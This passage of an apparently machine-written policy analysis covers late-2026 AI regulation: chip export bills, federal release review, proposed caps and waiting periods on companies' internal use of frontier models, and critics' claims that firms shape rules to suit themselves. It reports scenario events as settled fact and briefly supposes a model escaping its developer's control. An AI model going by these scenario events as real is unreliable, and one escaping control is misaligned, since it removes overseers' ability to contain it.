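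The Business Times attributes the bills' sudden progress to anger at Jensen Huang's testimony. That anger can explain only part of the progress, because Scott approved the bills before he led the hearing. The reports about Megaspeed and Huang's private life had already damaged Nvidia's position, and the hearing made it harder to defend the company in public.

If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban could expire in late June 2028, about seven months before the end of his term. The White House could then reopen Blackwell sales unless Congress extended the ban. The ban would not cover the older H200, so it would stop the executive from relaxing the rules further but leave the January 2026 changes in place. Trump could veto the whole bill, as he did with the 2020 defence bill, but Congress overrode that veto.

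The Remote Access Security Act, the fourth chip bill, is not on The Business Times' list. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first or negotiators have put its terms into another bill. However, BIS has already begun to address cloud access with its November rule on foreign data centres.

### Release review and internal limits

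The federal government has added no compulsory requirements to release review since it withdrew the June order on Anthropic's models, and companies may still decline to take part. The Senate draft would let the government block a model, but it was still a draft when the talks stalled.

Limits on internal development have even less support in Congress. The Sanders-Casar bill will also expire on January 3, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects should improve somewhat, since Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. A Democratic majority cannot impose a pause by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to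 override a veto from a president who has promised not to stifle AI. Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so a committee of the kind Slotkin wants may find it easier to expose what companies do internally than to limit it.

California could act without Trump. SB 27 has only just been introduced, and under the state's constitution the legislature normally has to wait 30 days before acting on a bill. An ordinary law takes effect the following January, so to apply from April 1, 2027, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires two-thirds of both houses. Democrats have held that many seats in recent years, but they could lose only a few votes and still pass it. With a simple majority, the cap and the lag would start in January 2028, too late if Lifland's group is right about 2027.

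| Status in early December 2026 | Chips | Release | Work inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force as law | BIS licensing rules, which BIS can change | State reporting rules | State reporting rules |
| Passed by one chamber | Remote Access Security Act | | |
| In the final defence bill, awaiting passage | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | | |
| Introduced | | Sanders-Casar bill | Sanders-Casar bill; SB 27 |
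| Voluntary | | Federal review; White House Accord | White House Accord; Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Draft or proposal | Slotkin's stop to chip sales | Senate draft; Amodei's outline | Amodei's outline; Slotkin's pause |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only limit on internal research that any leading company now follows. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and can drop it.

### Whether companies write rules to suit themselves

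Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost its competitors more. Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks Anthropic will revise its commitments whenever they get in the way, and that it was not worried enough to postpone selling its shares.

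Karpf argues more specifically that embedded evaluators lack the legal backing of bank supervisors and, because they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, a client whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf about little else, has also questioned METR's independence.

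The request for an antitrust exemption drew the same suspicion from people who want more regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse and suggests another way to organise safety talks until the US government has better leadership. Karpf cites an argument by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

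Some of the evidence supports these critics. Amodei is less enthusiastic about a cap on research compute than about rules based on risk assessment, and a cap would restrict Anthropic's work most directly. Anthropic adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for a law. Chip controls, which Amodei supports without reservation, impose no burden on Anthropic and may leave more chips for American buyers.

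The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most delay the company whose newest model speeds up research the most, and Amodei evidently thinks Anthropic is near the front. If the leader's newest model speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 and a competitor's by only 1.05, a 90-day wait would set the leader back 15 days and the competitor about four. Anthropic could still gain overall if the rule prevented something worse, such as a cap or a ban.

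Amodei's November essay also partly answers Karpf's complaint about self-regulation. The law it outlines would bind every frontier company, whereas a company that wanted only to regulate itself would have been content with the accord. Karpf's objection about pay remains, because a law can give evaluators a right of entry without raising their salaries to industry levels. METR's policy of not taking payment for its work removes one conflict of interest but does not stop its staff from leaving for better-paid jobs at the companies.

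A proposer's motives are weak evidence about a proposal's merits. The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models, yet it wants a longer wait than Amodei does and also a strict cap. Self-interest is more useful for predicting which clauses companies will fight over once a bill is advancing.

### Why some restrictions last

Chip controls may have succeeded because the losses fall on Nvidia, AMD, ASML and Chinese buyers rather than on the controls' supporters. Senators lose nothing, and American AI developers may even find chips easier to get. BIS's November rule fits this pattern, because it largely spares American data centre operators. A research cap would instead hurt some of the country's most valuable companies and the investors who have bet on their growth.

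Another explanation is that a restriction is more likely to survive if an agency already has the power to impose it or if Congress can attach it to a bill that has to pass. BIS has licensed exports for decades, and Congress passes a defence bill every year. No agency has clear authority to cap research, so a cap needs a new law that can pass on its own.

A restriction may also be more likely to survive bargaining if outsiders can see whether companies comply, which is easier with chips and public launches than with research inside a company.

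All three explanations are plausible, but several cases from 2025 and 2026 do not fit them.

| Measure | Do supporters avoid the cost? | Existing power or must-pass bill? | Is compliance visible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on Blackwell sales to China | Yes | Yes | Partly | Still in force |
| Near-ban on H200 sales to China | Yes | Yes | Partly | BIS relaxed it in January 2026 |
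| Gain AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Negotiators dropped it in 2025 |
| June order on Anthropic's models | No, since federal agencies lost them too | Yes, though lawyers dispute it | Yes | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| California's reporting rules on internal use | No, since Anthropic backed the law and has to comply | No | No | In force |

The administration relaxed its restrictions on H200 chips but kept those on Blackwell chips. Both sets of restrictions had the same supporters, cost the same companies money and rested on the same legal power, and inspectors could see about as much of either. None of the three explanations can account for the difference, because each applies equally to both chips.

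The difference lay in how much the White House thought it was giving up and what it got in return. The H200 was an older chip, Nvidia badly wanted to sell it, and the government would collect 25 per cent. Nvidia had always borne the cost of the near-ban, but by late 2025 it had influence with the president. A restriction that falls on a company outside the coalition is secure only while the company remains outside. Events a year later suggest the same, as Congress moved against Blackwell sales when few politicians wanted to be seen helping Huang.

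Existing legal authority explains how fast a restriction can start better than how long it will last. Commerce took two models offline within a day because it needed nobody's consent, and it could also reverse the decision without consent. BIS used the same discretion to relax the H200 policy, and the Trump administration used it to stop enforcing the diffusion rule. A statute takes longer to pass and is harder to undo, which is why the Blackwell restriction was put into the defence bill. But a provision in such a bill can still be dropped before the text is final. In 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to add it to two bills of this kind and supporters of the Gain AI Act tried the same with one, and all three attempts failed.

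Visibility is the weakest of the three. Anyone could check whether Fable 5 was offline, but the June order lasted only 18 days. California's rules on internal use have survived although the state has no independent way to check what companies tell it. Smugglers have evaded the chip controls for years, which has strengthened support for the controls. Prosecutors can show a jury crates of diverted chips, and senators can question Huang about Megaspeed on television. So it may matter more whether outsiders can see violations than whether they can see compliance. A company's breach of a research cap would be unlikely to cause a similar scandal unless an employee spoke out or a model escaped.

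Even a spectacular failure may not lead to a federal limit on research. The July attack on Hugging Face was public, embarrassing and frightening to many people in the industry. It has led to an open letter, several detailed proposals, a voluntary accord and a California bill, but no federal limit. Smuggling allegations hurt a chip company and its customers, whereas a response to the attack would have to restrain the companies that the administration relies on to stay ahead of China.

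A simpler account, which fits most of the cases, is that a restriction lasts in whatever form the people who can block it will accept. Trump could block federal review before release, and it survived after his staff cut the government's access from as much as 90 days to 30. The companies could refuse to sign an accord, and they got one that nobody can enforce. California's law passed after its authors settled for disclosure. This account could be made to fit any outcome after the event, since one can always find somebody who gave way. It is useful only if it identifies the people with a veto in advance, and five or six cases are too few to test it properly.

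The figures to watch in SB 27 are the ones the bill still leaves blank, for the cap, the lag and the fines. They determine nearly all of the burden on companies, which could end their opposition in return for mild figures. With a 50 per cent cap and a 14-day lag, for example, the law would hardly slow a company down.
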